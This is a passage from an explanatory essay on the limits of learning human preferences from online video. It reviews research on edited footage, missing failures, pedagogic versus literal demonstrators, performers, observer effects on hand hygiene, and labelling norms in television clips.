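A detector trained on COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs, had similar trouble with refrigerators. Its detections made with more than 90% confidence were right 96% of the time on COCO and 44% of the time on VLOG. It also labelled blotchy textures as giraffes. Fouhey and colleagues suspect that its training data lacked the right counterexamples. A search for pictures of giraffes does not return leopards, so a detector can succeed on the results by looking for blotches. Most of the false refrigerator detections came from scenes that hardly anyone would photograph, such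 as a person cleaning an empty bookshelf.

Newer models have since replaced these. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) compares a decade of models that describe images. It found that the older ones misidentified objects significantly more often in a set of images called CSB than in COCO, though less so as the years went on. They also left out more of what they had recognised. Multimodal language models, the current type, seldom left things out in either set. This is a different test from Fouhey and colleagues', but it suggests that better models have closed much of the gap in recognition. Better recognition doesn't correct for what the footage leaves out, however. A robot that has seen a hundred made beds for every unmade one may recognise both well and still conclude that people care a great deal about making beds.

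Vlogs do not fully correct this, because vloggers choose which mornings to film. Fouhey and colleagues concede that the routines are at some level "aspirational as opposed to accurate", but argue that the individual interactions are still realistic. A vlogger who claims to get up at seven every day for a cup of black coffee may not do so, but still pours the coffee on camera as people normally would.

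This reply is good if the machine is learning how hands and objects move, which was the purpose of VLOG, but much weaker if it is learning preferences. We learn most about what a person wants from when they get up, what they choose to drink and the order of events, which are the parts that Fouhey and colleagues concede.

### When the words and the picture disagree

Narration might fill some of the gaps, because a vlogger can describe what the camera missed. But MineCLIP, the Minecraft reward model, relied on spoken words matching what was on screen, and in videos of real life they often don't match.

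Miech, Zhukov and colleagues (2019), in *HowTo100M*, collected 1.22 million narrated YouTube videos, most of them instructional, and cut them into 136 million clips, each paired with the words spoken during it. They inspected 400 pairs and found that in 51% of them, the clip showed at least one object or action the narrator mentioned. Han, Xie and Zisserman (2022), in *Temporal Alignment Networks for Long-term Video*, checked each sentence in ten hours of the dataset's cooking and entertaining videos. Only 30% of the sentences matched anything visible in the video, and 15% matched what was on screen as the narrator spoke. The figures differ partly because Miech and colleagues used a more lenient test, which a clip could pass by briefly showing a bowl when the narrator said "bowl".

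Vlogs also seem to leave out most of the actions that vloggers mention. Ignat, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *When Did It Happen?*, used a program to extract 13,380 possible actions from vloggers' speech and found that 3,131 of them (23%) were visible in the videos. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the program also extracted phrases that were not actions. One vlogger mentions drinking coffee only to explain using a melatonin spray, and the video never shows the coffee.

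The sentences that match nothing on screen include greetings and chat, but also remarks about how the food tastes and what an action will lead to. Han and colleagues treat them as noise, which makes sense for matching words to pictures. They train two networks and focus on the sentences that both networks match to overlapping moments in the video. Their best version treats half of the sentences as matching nothing. It finds the right moment for 49.4% of the sentences that do match something, compared with 31.3% for an earlier model.

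Removing speech that doesn't match the video can harm a system that learns preferences. The remark "My children won't eat it with this much garlic" matches nothing on screen, but it is better evidence about what someone wants than ten minutes of chopping footage.

Miech and colleagues narrowed the subject matter before anyone looked at the narration. They took their tasks from WikiHow, a website of instructions, and kept only physical ones. They dropped whole categories, such as relationships and finance, and tasks built on verbs like "accept" and "feel". They excluded "choosing a gift" as too abstract, although it depends heavily on working out what another person would like. They also rejected videos longer than 2,000 seconds (about 33 minutes) and those with fewer than 100 views, on the grounds that videos with so few views are often poor or amateurish. The view limit meant that the platform's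 promotion of videos affected which ones entered the collection.

### From 230 million videos to half a per cent

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) filtered videos on a far larger scale in *ZEGO*, looking for continuous first-person footage of hands at work to train robots. They ran about 900,000 searches in many languages, on subjects such as crafts, repairs, cooking and cleaning, and found roughly 230 million candidate videos. Most showed people talking, slideshows, distant views of someone else working, or products sitting still.

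Downloading every candidate video would have been wasteful, so the researchers first looked at between 5 and 256 still images from each. They kept a video only if at least 16% of the images seemed to show hands at work and more of the images looked first-person than third-person. About 96% of the candidates failed. The coffee clip would have failed too, because it shows the woman from across the room.

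This left 6.66 million videos, lasting 2.07 million hours. After checks on resolution, frame rate and frozen pictures, a program located every cut and dropped all shots of ten seconds or less. Two hand-tracking models then processed one frame per second of the remainder. This step allowed a hand to disappear for up to two seconds, or fingers to be hidden for up to five, because tools often block the view. It excluded the hands of anyone whose face was visible. Finally, the program cut any stretch in which the hands stayed still for three seconds or barely moved for six, and again dropped clips that were now too short, which left only 15% of the hours.

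A general-purpose AI model, GPT-6 Astra, checked a sample of 366,554 clips from the results and accepted about 90%. Most of the rejected clips were third-person views in which the face happened to be out of frame, and a few showed driving, video games or animation.

Pan and colleagues multiply the three survival rates:

0.04 × 0.1516 × 0.8979 ≈ 0.0054

The reported overall yield of 0.54% is rough, because it combines a 4% rate that counts videos with two rates that count hours. The published dataset has 5.1 million clips totaling 39,400 hours, and half of the clips are no longer than 19 seconds.

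A smaller experiment shows more clearly what editing does to ordinary uploads. Pan and colleagues ran the later filters on 200 randomly chosen videos, without the check on still images. The videos lasted 117.55 hours and contained 44,071 shots, averaging under ten seconds each. The ten-second rule removed 86% of the shots but only 29% of the running time. Requiring continuous hand activity reduced the remaining 84 hours to 12.56. Cutting still moments removed another 2.19 hours, leaving about 9% of the original footage.

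Pan and colleagues treat those 2.19 hours as pauses and passive holding, which are of no use to a robot that needs to learn movement. Some of that time may have been hesitation. If someone takes a jar of chilli from the shelf, holds it for four seconds and puts it back, those four seconds are the best evidence in the clip that they were undecided. The filter would remove the four seconds and keep the reaching, provided enough movement was left on either side.

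### A three-hour stew in four minutes

Cutting also affects inference by making tasks look quick and easy. Suppose a cook spends three hours making a stew and edits the video down to four minutes. In this invented example, each hour of cooking reduces the cook's reward by 2 units. The cook could instead have spent a quarter of an hour making a sandwich worth 6 units, for a net value of 5.5. One stew in four burns, and a burnt stew is worth nothing.

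If the cook chooses whatever is better on average, then making the stew tells us something about V, the value of a good stew:

0.75 × V − 3 × 2 > 5.5, so V > 15.3

A learner that takes the video at face value believes that the stew takes a fifteenth of an hour and always succeeds:

V − (1/15) × 2 > 5.5, so V > 5.6

Both calculations show that the cook wanted the stew more than the sandwich. But the learner has lost most of the evidence about how much more, because that evidence was in the hours and risk the cook accepted.

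The error reverses if the learner already knows how much someone values the result. Suppose another person has told the machine that a good stew is worth 12 to them. Making one is actually worth 0.75 × 12 − 6 = 3, less than the sandwich, but the machine would estimate 11.9 from the video. It would therefore recommend the stew on a weekday evening, and the person would eat at ten o'clock, or not at all if the stew failed.

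Some learners would not mistake a step's screen time for its real duration, because narrators often say how long things take. In one transcript from Ignat, Burdick and colleagues' collection, a vlogger tells viewers to bake something for "about six hours" and takes it out of the oven some 20 seconds later. Annotators marked the baking as visible, although the video can have shown very little of it. A model that uses the transcript, or was trained on a few recipes, has evidence that the baking takes much longer than 20 seconds. Methods that use only the frames, like Shang and Ryoo's step-by-step matching, are more likely to underestimate the time. Effort and risk are harder to recover than time, since a cook has to give the oven time for the recipe to work but can leave out failed attempts.

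Uncut footage of the stew would not have passed the filters either. HowTo100M excludes three-hour videos because of their length, and ZEGO would remove the simmering because no hands are moving.

### Mistakes and recoveries

According to *How to Correctly Make Mistakes* (2026), people in real kitchens and workshops skip steps, do them in the wrong order, pick up the wrong tool or do something slightly badly. They often recover, for example by redoing a step or undoing the damage. Collections of expert demonstrations contain almost none of this because, as *GuideMe* (2026) points out, the experts get every step right. A learner therefore never sees anyone correct a mistake.

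The missing mistakes would also have been evidence of what people care about. Someone who scrapes off burnt cheese and serves the rest has different standards from someone who starts again. People also apologise, complain or look guilty when they make mistakes, so cutting the mistakes removes some of the few signs that a norm exists.

One remedy is to put mistakes back artificially. *How to Correctly Make Mistakes* describes a program that adds five kinds of error, along with realistic corrections, to existing videos of procedures. This can help an assistant notice when a step has gone wrong. But a programmer decides how often the errors occur and how people respond to them, so the additions cannot show how much effort real people are willing to make.

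Leaving failures out of training data measurably affects the trained system, although the clearest evidence comes from robot recordings rather than web video. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, studied world models, which predict what will happen if a robot takes a given action. They altered the actions in successful simulator demonstrations, for instance by loosening the grip or releasing an object too early, and ran each altered version to see whether it failed. A model further trained on the simulator's official data gave 80% of 484 failing actions a score above 0.5, where a higher score means success is more likely. When the extra training included altered actions and their true outcomes, the figure fell to an average of 38% over four training runs.

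Xu and colleagues compared the model's predicted images with recordings of a physical robot arm succeeding and failing. After further training on successes alone, the model's predictions for failing actions looked more like success than failure in 90% of cases. When the training also included failures, the figure was 33%.

A model could achieve such a drop by predicting failure more often across all actions. Xu and colleagues checked for this and found that, in the main simulated test, the repaired model also became better at telling successes from failures. But it raised more false alarms, predicting failure for 38% of successful actions instead of 31%. The repair hardly helped on one set of longer tasks, where the model predicted failure for almost everything both before and after.

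The kind of failure mattered too. Xu and colleagues compared training on their altered demonstrations with training on the same number of new failures from the robot itself. On average, the model scored successful actions 0.124 higher than failing ones after training on the altered demonstrations, but only 0.014 higher after training on the robot's own failures. Altered demonstrations show two actions from the same starting point, one that works and one that doesn't. A video-maker's rejected takes offer nearly the same comparison, with the same kitchen and pan but a slightly different flick of the wrist, and an editor normally throws them away.

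*MiraBench* (2026) gives an example of this bias. In the original recording, a robot failed to lift a milk carton, but a video-generating model asked to reproduce the attempt showed the robot lifting it cleanly. *MiraBench* attributes this to training footage in which most attempts succeeded.

But a world model can depict failures even when its final training included only successful demonstrations. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) describes one such model, Prophet, which produced realistic failures such as a robot arm stopping short of its target or drifting away after touching it. However, Prophet may have learned about failures in earlier training. Producing some plausible failures is also easier than what Xu and colleagues tested, which was predicting a failure every time an action would really fail.

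Models that judge robots have a related weakness. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a review, finds that they learn mostly from successful demonstrations and artificial failures. General vision-language models detect dropped objects far more often than misplaced ones, and larger versions of a model score much like smaller ones. Misplacement is the more worrying error for preference learning because a mug on the wrong shelf is a mistake only given how somebody wants the kitchen arranged, whereas anyone can see that a drop is an accident.

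### Letting a robot learn from its own failures

If videos of people lack failures, a robot can produce its own. But a failed attempt shows what went wrong, not what would have worked. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Learning from Failure* with a method called Dynamics-Guided Action Correction.

They first train three models on videos of people. A policy proposes actions, a dynamics model predicts what each action would lead to, and a value model estimates how close the result is to success. Because the videos contain few human failures and no robot failures, the robot then spends about three hours trying simple actions by itself. The researchers use these roughly 400 attempts, about 27% of which failed, to adjust the dynamics and value models. They also train the policy on 25 demonstrations of each task by a person steering the robot.

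Next, the robot attempts the task 20 times, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. For each moment of a failed attempt, the method searches the successful attempts for a similar-looking scene at about the same stage. If it finds one, it generates several alternative actions that suit the failed situation but are biased towards what worked in the successful one. The dynamics model predicts the outcome of each action, and the value model picks the best. That action replaces the original in the training data, and the policy trains on the corrected record.

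After two such rounds, the average success rate over seven tasks on two robots rose from 40% to 81%. Chen and colleagues also tested the corrections directly by returning the robot to 30 situations where it had gone wrong. The action the models ranked highest corrected the error in 19 of them, and the action they ranked lowest did so in only 1.

On the five tasks that Chen and colleagues used for comparisons, the robot succeeded 85.3% of the time with the human videos and 52% without them. So footage with few failures can still help a robot learn from its own failures, because the footage shows how objects respond to hands. However, the videos came from collections that researchers had recorded for the purpose, so the experiment does not establish that edited uploads would work as well.

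The method corrects small errors best. Of 37 failed attempts the researchers examined, 8 had changed the scene so much that the robot could no longer complete the task. The method should have offered no corrections for these, but 18% of their frames passed all its checks.

This is a strong answer to the worry that robots trained on polished videos will be incompetent. It helps much less with inferring preferences, because a person still decides which attempts count as successes. The robot learns how to reach a goal that someone has already given it.

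Practice could also teach the robot that the stew takes three hours and sometimes burns. But the sacrifice and the risk may be different for the cook. Waiting by the stove may be no sacrifice for a robot, while the cook gave up an evening. And a robot with a clumsy gripper might ruin half its stews, while a cook who has made the dish fifty times ruins almost none. If the robot used its own failure rate in the calculation above, it would conclude that the cook valued the stew at more than 23, when a cook who never burns it need only value it at more than 11.5.

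## How do people act differently when they are showing rather than doing?

A video can mislead even if nobody edits it, because people behave differently when they know someone will watch, sometimes in order to teach. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016) uses cooking a chicken as an example. Someone making dinner works as efficiently as possible while keeping the raw meat away from other food. Someone teaching a complete beginner might also make sure the beginner sees them wash their hands thoroughly, to show that raw meat should not touch anything else.

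The person making dinner is a literal demonstrator, who does the task without considering an observer, while the person with the beginner is a pedagogic demonstrator, who changes their behaviour so that an observer will learn the goal. Inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes literal demonstrators, so Ho and colleagues asked how showing differs from doing and whether showing helps or hinders a standard learner.

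### Choosing the most telling path

Their model of a teacher contains a model of an observer, which in turn contains a model of someone just doing the task. For the doing, they use the Boltzmann model to get the likelihood of a demonstration D under each reward function R. The observer assumes that the person is just doing the task, gives every candidate reward function the same prior probability, and applies Bayes' rule to get the posterior, P_observing(R | D). The teacher knows the true R and favours demonstrations that would lead this observer to it:

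P_showing(D | R) = P_observing(R | D)^β / Σ_D′ P_observing(R | D′)^β

The sum covers every demonstration D′ that the teacher could give, and β measures how strongly the teacher favours informative ones. The teacher picks at random when β is 0 and always picks the most informative demonstration when it is very high.

Suppose a teacher wants to convey the idea of even numbers with three examples. Someone drawing even numbers at random is as likely to draw 2, 2, 2 as 2, 18, 202. But a learner who saw 2, 2, 2 would probably think the idea was "the number 2", so a teacher should prefer 2, 18, 202.

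The showing formula has no term for effort. Ho and colleagues cap the length of a demonstration and exclude those that a literal demonstrator would almost never produce, but within those limits the formula does not penalize longer routes. The model therefore predicts that teachers will take detours. It also predicts that they will loop back and repeat steps, because each repetition adds evidence for the true goal.

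To see whether people do this, Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people online and excluded one because of missing data. The participants moved around a small grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The researchers told the others that their bonus would depend on how well a partner did after seeing their moves.

One goal was above and to the right of the start, and another was in the lower right corner. A person going to the upper goal could move right first or up first. Moving right first initially looked like heading for the corner, so moving up first was more informative. Across the two goals for which the model predicted a difference, people who were showing took the more informative path an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing the task. The people who were showing chose it more often even though reaching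 the goal would reveal its location anyway.

For the corner goal, the model predicted no difference between showing and doing, but people who were showing swerved more. On average, they changed direction more than once on 0.83 trials, compared with 0.26 for people who were doing. Ho and colleagues suggest that those who were showing may have been trying to look as if they were heading straight for the corner.

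A further experiment recruited another 60 people, excluded two, and used a grid of coloured tiles. Orange, purple and cyan could each be safe or carry a 2-point penalty, which gave eight possible reward functions. White tiles were always safe, and reaching the yellow goal earned 10 points. Participants learned how the game worked and were then told which colours were safe. Some played only for their own points, while others also earned the points that another person would score on a different grid after watching them.

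People who were just playing took efficient routes. Those who were showing wandered through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and went back and forth across the border between two safe colours. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those just playing. After first stepping on a coloured tile, they spent 87% of their moves on colours, compared with 82% for the other group. Extra steps on safe tiles didn't lose them points, but a cook who repeats a step for the camera uses up time and ingredients, so showing in a real kitchen is probably more restrained.

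Ho and colleagues then used a standard algorithm to find the reward function under which the recorded moves would be most probable. Its estimates were closer to the true rewards when it learned from people who were showing than from people who were doing, although it assumed that everyone was just doing the task. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021), a review, relates this result to work on robots that move so that people can easily read their intentions.

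However, Ho and colleagues helped the algorithm by letting it assign a positive value only to the goal. From a loop over purple tiles, it could therefore infer only that purple was harmless. Without that restriction, it could have inferred that the person enjoyed purple. A machine that learns from cooking videos can't rule out enjoyment in this way, because people do enjoy parts of cooking.

### Is it safer to assume that people are teaching?

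A learner that knows it is watching a teacher can also draw conclusions from what the teacher did not do, so in theory it can learn more from the same demonstration. But Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, point out that a robot may not know whether a person is teaching. They ask whether it does less harm to wrongly assume that the person is teaching or to wrongly assume that they are not.

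In one example, walking on the pavement is known to be allowed, and a robot has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed too. Both routes are equally good, so a literal demonstrator takes each one half the time if the grass is allowed, and keeps to the pavement if it isn't.

Suppose the robot starts by giving each rule a probability of 50% and then sees someone keep to the pavement. A literal learner, meaning one that assumes a literal demonstrator, calculates the probability that people may walk on the grass as

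(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3

A pedagogic demonstrator who knew that the grass was fine would always walk on it, because that is the only way to show it. A pedagogic learner, which assumes that it is watching such a person, therefore calculates

(0.5 × 0) / (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1) = 0

Ho and colleagues' formula gives the same answer when β is very high. If β were 1, the teacher would still use the pavement a quarter of the time, and the learner's answer would be 1/5.

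Now suppose the person was walking to work and never noticed the robot. The pedagogic learner has become certain that people may not walk on the grass, even though a literal demonstrator who may walk on it stays off half of the time. Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of 0, so no later evidence can correct the error. A literal learner watching a teacher makes a milder mistake. It still gives a probability of 1/3 to something the teacher has ruled out, but more demonstrations will lower that probability.

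To compare the four combinations, we give each learner a penalty equal to the squared difference between 1 and the probability it assigned to the true rule. The table shows the penalty averaged over the two possible rules.

| | Literal learner | Pedagogic learner |
|---|---|---|
| Literal demonstrator | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Pedagogic demonstrator | 0.06 | 0 |

If the demonstrator is teaching and the learner assumes so, the learner always gets the right answer. But wrongly assuming that someone is teaching is about four times as harmful as failing to notice that they are.

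Milli and Dragan proved that a pedagogic learner watching a literal demonstrator never does better than a literal learner watching a pedagogic one, whatever the task, provided that the person and the learner share a payoff. Let U(H, L) be that payoff when the demonstrator is H and the learner is L. Then

U(H_ped, L_ped) ≥ U(H_ped, L_lit) ≥ U(H_lit, L_lit) ≥ U(H_lit, L_ped)

The left-hand inequality holds because the pedagogic learner is by definition the best response to a pedagogic demonstrator, and the right-hand one holds because the literal learner is by definition the best response to a literal demonstrator. The middle one holds because a pedagogic demonstrator adapts to the literal learner, and so does at least as well with it as someone who isn't trying to teach. The proof requires only that trying to teach does not make things worse, so the demonstrator need not teach well.

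This ranks the two mistakes, but it does not make the literal learner better overall. If most people are teaching, a pedagogic learner could still do better. Milli and Dragan tested this by counting how often each learner identified the correct reward function out of eight, using the demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' coloured grid.

As the proof predicts, the pedagogic learner did significantly worse with people who were just playing than the literal learner did with people who were teaching. Surprisingly, even when people were teaching, the literal learner did slightly better than the pedagogic learner, though the difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic learner did better than the literal learner with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, so the problem was that real teachers do not behave like the model.

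One reason is that some of them may not have been teaching at all. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70.0% of the people in the teaching group, while the literal model fit better for 89.7% of the other group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which only 70% taught, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed. An accuracy of 90% would still have beaten the literal learner, so people must also have departed from the pedagogic model in ways that nobody has identified.

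Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic learner a more accurate model of people, which allowed for those who mix teaching with ordinary play. The new model predicted the demonstrations far better, but the learner inferred the rewards no more accurately. They explain how this can happen with a small example of nine observations, in which one model makes the observations four times as probable as another does but is worse at identifying the rewards behind them. If only one reward would ever produce a certain behaviour, seeing that behaviour identifies the reward, whether the model gives it a high or low probability. Predicting such behaviour more accurately therefore improves a model's predictions but not its inferences, which depend on how it treats ambiguous behaviour, such as keeping to the pavement.

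### When the demonstrator wants something from the audience

Russell's assistance game assumes that the person and the robot share a payoff. This is reasonable when a person is teaching their own robot, but a video-maker may benefit from something else.

In their tests, Milli and Dragan model a teacher as someone who collects an adjusted reward at each step:

r′ = r + κ × (increase in the learner's belief in the true reward function)

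Here r is the ordinary reward for doing the task, and κ is how much the person cares about teaching. To describe a performer, we could replace the part in brackets with the viewers' admiration, their laughter or the money they spend, none of which has to make anyone's beliefs more accurate.

In the grass example, suppose a company that sells picnic blankets films a man who walks across the grass whether or not the rules permit it. Both learners become certain that people may walk on the grass. If the two rules are equally likely, their average penalty is 0.5. A learner that ignored the clip and stayed at 50% would have a penalty of only 0.25. The proof fails at the middle inequality because the man does better than a literal demonstrator by the company's standards but not by the learner's.

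Literal interpretation can still do less damage than pedagogic interpretation. If the man always keeps to the pavement because the light is better there, the literal learner's average penalty is 0.28 and the pedagogic learner's is 0.5, because the literal learner draws a weaker conclusion from the clip. But this advantage has not been proven for performers in general, and even here, ignoring the clip would have been slightly better.

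*Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023) measured how much a performance can mislead human viewers. The paper describes acting as choosing actions that will lead an audience to infer something, whether or not it is true. Its program searches for the animation that gives the desired impression to a simulated viewer, who infers goals from actions.

In one test, researchers animated a jumping lamp dragging a box up a hill. The honest animations used either a light box or one five times as heavy. In a mimed version, the box was light but the lamp moved as if it were heavy. The researchers showed pairs of animations to 35 people, who did not know that a lamp could mime, and asked which box was heavier. When both animations were honest, viewers identified the heavier box 97% of the time. When the mimed box was paired with an equally light one, 95.7% of viewers thought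 the mimed box was heavier. When it was paired with the box five times as heavy, 68.6% still chose the mimed one.

The same technique can also make the truth clearer. Chandra and colleagues animated a robot that wanted to help a walking cube of cheese reach its goal. When the robot did what was best, only 6% of viewers recognised that it was helping, in part because the cheese often reached the goal without help. When the program chose the animation for its effect on viewers, 73% recognised it. A learner can't assume that acted behaviour is less informative than natural behaviour, because that depends on whether the actor wants the audience to believe something true.

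Nobody in these studies trained a machine on performers with different motives, so this is an argument rather than a measured effect. A cookery teacher tossing a pancake might swing the pan slowly and widely so that pupils can see when the wrist turns. The exaggeration draws attention to the part of the movement that makes the toss work, and a learner that gives that part extra weight will learn faster.

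A cook who wants admiration tosses a pancake nearly to the ceiling, but may use a spatula when nobody is watching. The high toss impresses people because it is difficult and unnecessary. A learner that assumes the cook is teaching will infer that height matters for good pancakes, while one that assumes the cook is cooking as usual will infer that the cook likes high tosses.

In Ho and colleagues' coloured grid, repeating a move signalled to the observer that the move was safe. A comedian might instead drop three pancakes in a row because the repetition gets a bigger laugh. A machine that interpreted this as teaching would learn that dropping pancakes is fine.

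A presenter selling a non-stick pan scrapes and sighs over an ordinary one, then lets a perfect pancake slide out of the new one. The presenter is miming effort, like the lamp with the light box. A learner that treats the struggle as real will overestimate how much trouble an ordinary pan causes, and so how much people would pay to avoid that trouble. This error may be the hardest to notice, because the clip looks like a lesson and does show how to make a pancake.

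### How people recognise behaviour that is meant for them

Human viewers take some account of whether a person is acting for an audience. Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, showed people videos of a moving dot, which they described as a person walking, seen from above, and asked whether the person was trying to communicate. People rated a path as more communicative the less it looked like an efficient way of getting anywhere (a correlation of 0.80). Adding repetitions raised the ratings further.

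People also took the surroundings into account. When the researchers added barriers that explained a strange path, its average rating fell from 4.64 to 2.99 out of 7. In videos of a woman making unfamiliar hand movements, viewers again took unusual and repeated ones as attempts to communicate. The Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon, had the same intuitions, so these don't seem to come from watching a lot of video.

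A machine could use the same test and flag a movement as possibly performed when no practical goal explains it. This would probably catch the loops in Ho and colleagues' experiment. But the machine would need to see the surroundings, which a tightly framed clip can leave out. Skilled performers can also disguise a showy movement by giving it a practical purpose. Pouring hot water in a slow spiral looks good on camera, but it also wets the coffee grounds evenly. Chandra and colleagues built this kind of disguise into their program for the robot and the cheese by rewarding animations in which the characters seemed rational to the simulated viewer.

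Even when people know that someone had an audience, they discount the behaviour only a little. *Virtue Discounting* (Kraft-Todd, Kleiman-Weiner and Young, 2023) reports 14 experiments in which 9,360 participants in total read about a woman's generous or impartial acts and rated how generous or impartial she was. On a 100-point scale, she averaged 72 when she acted in public and 82 when she acted in private. Some descriptions also mentioned her motive, which exaggerates the gap. When the descriptions left her motive open, the gap was about 6 points.

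When the motive was stated, whether principle or reputation, acting in public made no significant difference to the ratings. This suggests that people use the presence of an audience as a clue to the motive and stop relying on it once they know the motive. A learner could likewise rely less on the presence of an audience when it has evidence of why someone made a video, such as a discount code in the description. However, the ratings only measure how people judge such behaviour, so a machine that copied the 6-point discount would copy a human habit that may be too lenient or too harsh.

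### Washing hands when someone is watching

People can change their behaviour for an observer without intending to teach or entertain anyone. Hospitals have measured this because they need to know how often staff disinfect their hands. *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations* (Rahe, Exner and Kruse, 2026) reports a six-week study of a German intensive care unit. Disinfectant dispensers recorded every use over Wi-Fi, and on ten mornings a trained student stood in the rooms and openly noted whether staff followed the rules.

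When a student observed them, staff disinfected their hands 70% of the times the rules required it. Rahe and colleagues compared dispenser use on mornings with and without the student, and estimate that the usual rate is about 53%. It may be even lower, because they also report 3.9 uses per patient per hour with the student present and 2.6 without, a drop that would put the rate at about 47%. Dispenser use rose when the observation started and returned to its previous level as soon as it stopped. The staff had just had extra training, so ignorance of the rules can't explain the difference.

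The Hawthorne effect is a change in behaviour caused by being observed. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* lists earlier comparisons of open and secret observation that found differences of 7 to 34 percentage points.

Casaroto, Generoso and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, monitored two rooms of a Brazilian intensive care unit around the clock with an infrared camera and electronic dispensers. The system recorded that staff disinfected their hands on 70.6% of occasions when a human observer was present, and on 40.3% of more than 26,000 occasions when none was. The observers were doctors in uniform who did not reveal what they were checking, so a colleague's presence may have been enough to change behavior. Some of the gap could also reflect the time of day, since the observers stayed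 for up to 15 minutes a day.

With these figures, a learner could infer opposite preferences depending on whether the staff it saw had an audience. In the Boltzmann model with two options and α at 1, the difference in value between the options is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of choosing the first. A learner that saw only the occasions with an observer would calculate that disinfecting is worth 0.88 more to the staff than skipping it. A learner that saw only the other occasions would calculate that disinfecting is worth 0.39 less.

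Staff in the Brazilian study were always on camera, but they behaved much better when a colleague was also watching. A small camera that people have got used to may therefore record fairly natural behaviour, though a conspicuous one can change what people do. *Video Surveillance Captures Student Hand Hygiene Behavior* (Pickering, Blum and colleagues, 2014) studied four primary schools in Nairobi, where school staff had told the pupils about the cameras. At the two schools with soap, pupils cleaned their hands after 45% of toilet visits when both a camera and a human observer were present, and after 36% with only the observer. Some stared or pointed at the camera while they washed. At the two schools with hand sanitiser, where the rate was already above 80%, the camera made no difference.

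The camera also changed what the adults did. A teacher at one of the soap schools said they made sure there was water in the tank when the camera was there. Anyone watching the footage would have overestimated both how often pupils had water and how often they chose to wash. In the video recordings, pupils cleaned their hands after 71% of visits when somebody else was in view and 48% when they were alone, although differences between the schools account for much of that gap.

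People also adjust their behaviour when they know that a machine is learning from it. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), 213 people played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. Those who knew their choices would train an AI rejected unfair offers of $1 to $3 more often than the others did. In another experiment, people did this even when they would never meet the AI. Rejecting an unfair offer cost them at most 15 cents, because their bonus was only 5% of a single round. But *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), by the same researchers, reports five studies in which people changed their behaviour to instil routines in an AI.

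A literal learner would overestimate how much money these players normally give up for fairness. Whether it would also be wrong about their preferences depends on what they would endorse. A player who accepts $2 in private may still sincerely want machines to offer $5. A tired nurse who skips the disinfectant may still think everyone should use it. In both cases, what people do for an audience could be closer to what they endorse than what they do alone. The pancake cook, by contrast, has no reason to want everyone to toss pancakes to the ceiling.

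The change in behaviour can be evidence of a norm. If nurses disinfect their hands more often when a colleague walks in, they probably expect the colleague to disapprove if they don't. A learner needs recordings of the same people with and without an audience to use this evidence. The hospital in São Paulo had both, but someone who uploads a morning routine publishes only the mornings they filmed for viewers.

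## What do scripted scenes and posed faces teach about feelings and norms?

A sitcom may contain better evidence about norms than a vlog does, even though writers script every line. Sitcom characters often break rules, which prompts the complaints and apologies that a learner of norms needs. The woman in the coffee clip breaks no rules, and nobody else is in the kitchen to object if she does.

In 2016, a team at MIT led by Carl Vondrick trained a program on online videos and television shows, including *The Office*, to predict whether two people were about to hug, kiss, shake hands or high-five. The program could choose only among those four actions. Video models can now describe a whole scene in words, so researchers can ask them about norms directly.

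### Labelling norms in television clips

*VIDEONORMS* (Varimalla, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such models can tell when a television character follows or breaks a norm. It uses four US shows (*Suits*, *The Office*, *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*) and four Chinese ones (*The Best Partner*, *Amazing Night*, *iPartment* and *Home With Kids*). Each country's set has one workplace drama, one workplace comedy and two comedies about friends or family. The researchers took five to seven excerpts of each show from YouTube, since these are easier to download than whole episodes, and cut them into 15-second clips, which typically contain one norm each.

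A large video model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, drafted the labels. For each clip, it picked a category, such as greeting, apology or criticism, and wrote a norm relevant to the scene and typical of the culture. It also recorded whether the character followed the norm and listed the words and gestures that showed this. The researchers had first tried asking people to write the norms from scratch, but each clip had so many possible norms that people could easily disagree, and the work was slow and tiring.

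Three annotators from each country, all lifelong residents, then checked every draft. The US annotators changed 18.28% to 26.04% of the entries, depending on the show, and the Chinese annotators changed 42.35% to 53.39%. The US annotators reversed or edited the verdict on whether the character had followed the norm 13.62% of the time, compared with 26.28% for the Chinese annotators.

Varimalla and colleagues take this as a warning against labelling norms automatically, especially for cultures that are scarce in a model's training data. That is probably right, but all three Chinese annotators agreed on only 14.2% of the Chinese items, compared with 54.0% agreement among the US annotators on the US items. Some of the Chinese annotators' changes may therefore reflect differences of opinion rather than mistakes by the model. When annotators agreed on which norm applied, they usually also agreed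 on whether the character had followed it, so naming the norm was the harder part.

For their benchmark, the researchers kept 542 items on which people agreed. If the three annotators split two to one, two more people voted, and the item stayed only if four of the five agreed. This gives each item a clear right answer, but it removes the norms that people from the same country interpret differently. A machine used among those people would need to handle these norms with special care.

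### What the models recognised

Varimalla and colleagues gave seven freely downloadable video models a clip, its transcript and a norm, and asked whether the character had followed or broken the norm. They scored the answers with a measure called macro F1. For each of the two answers, F1 combines precision P, the share of times the model was right when it gave that answer, with recall R, the share of the relevant cases it caught:

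F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

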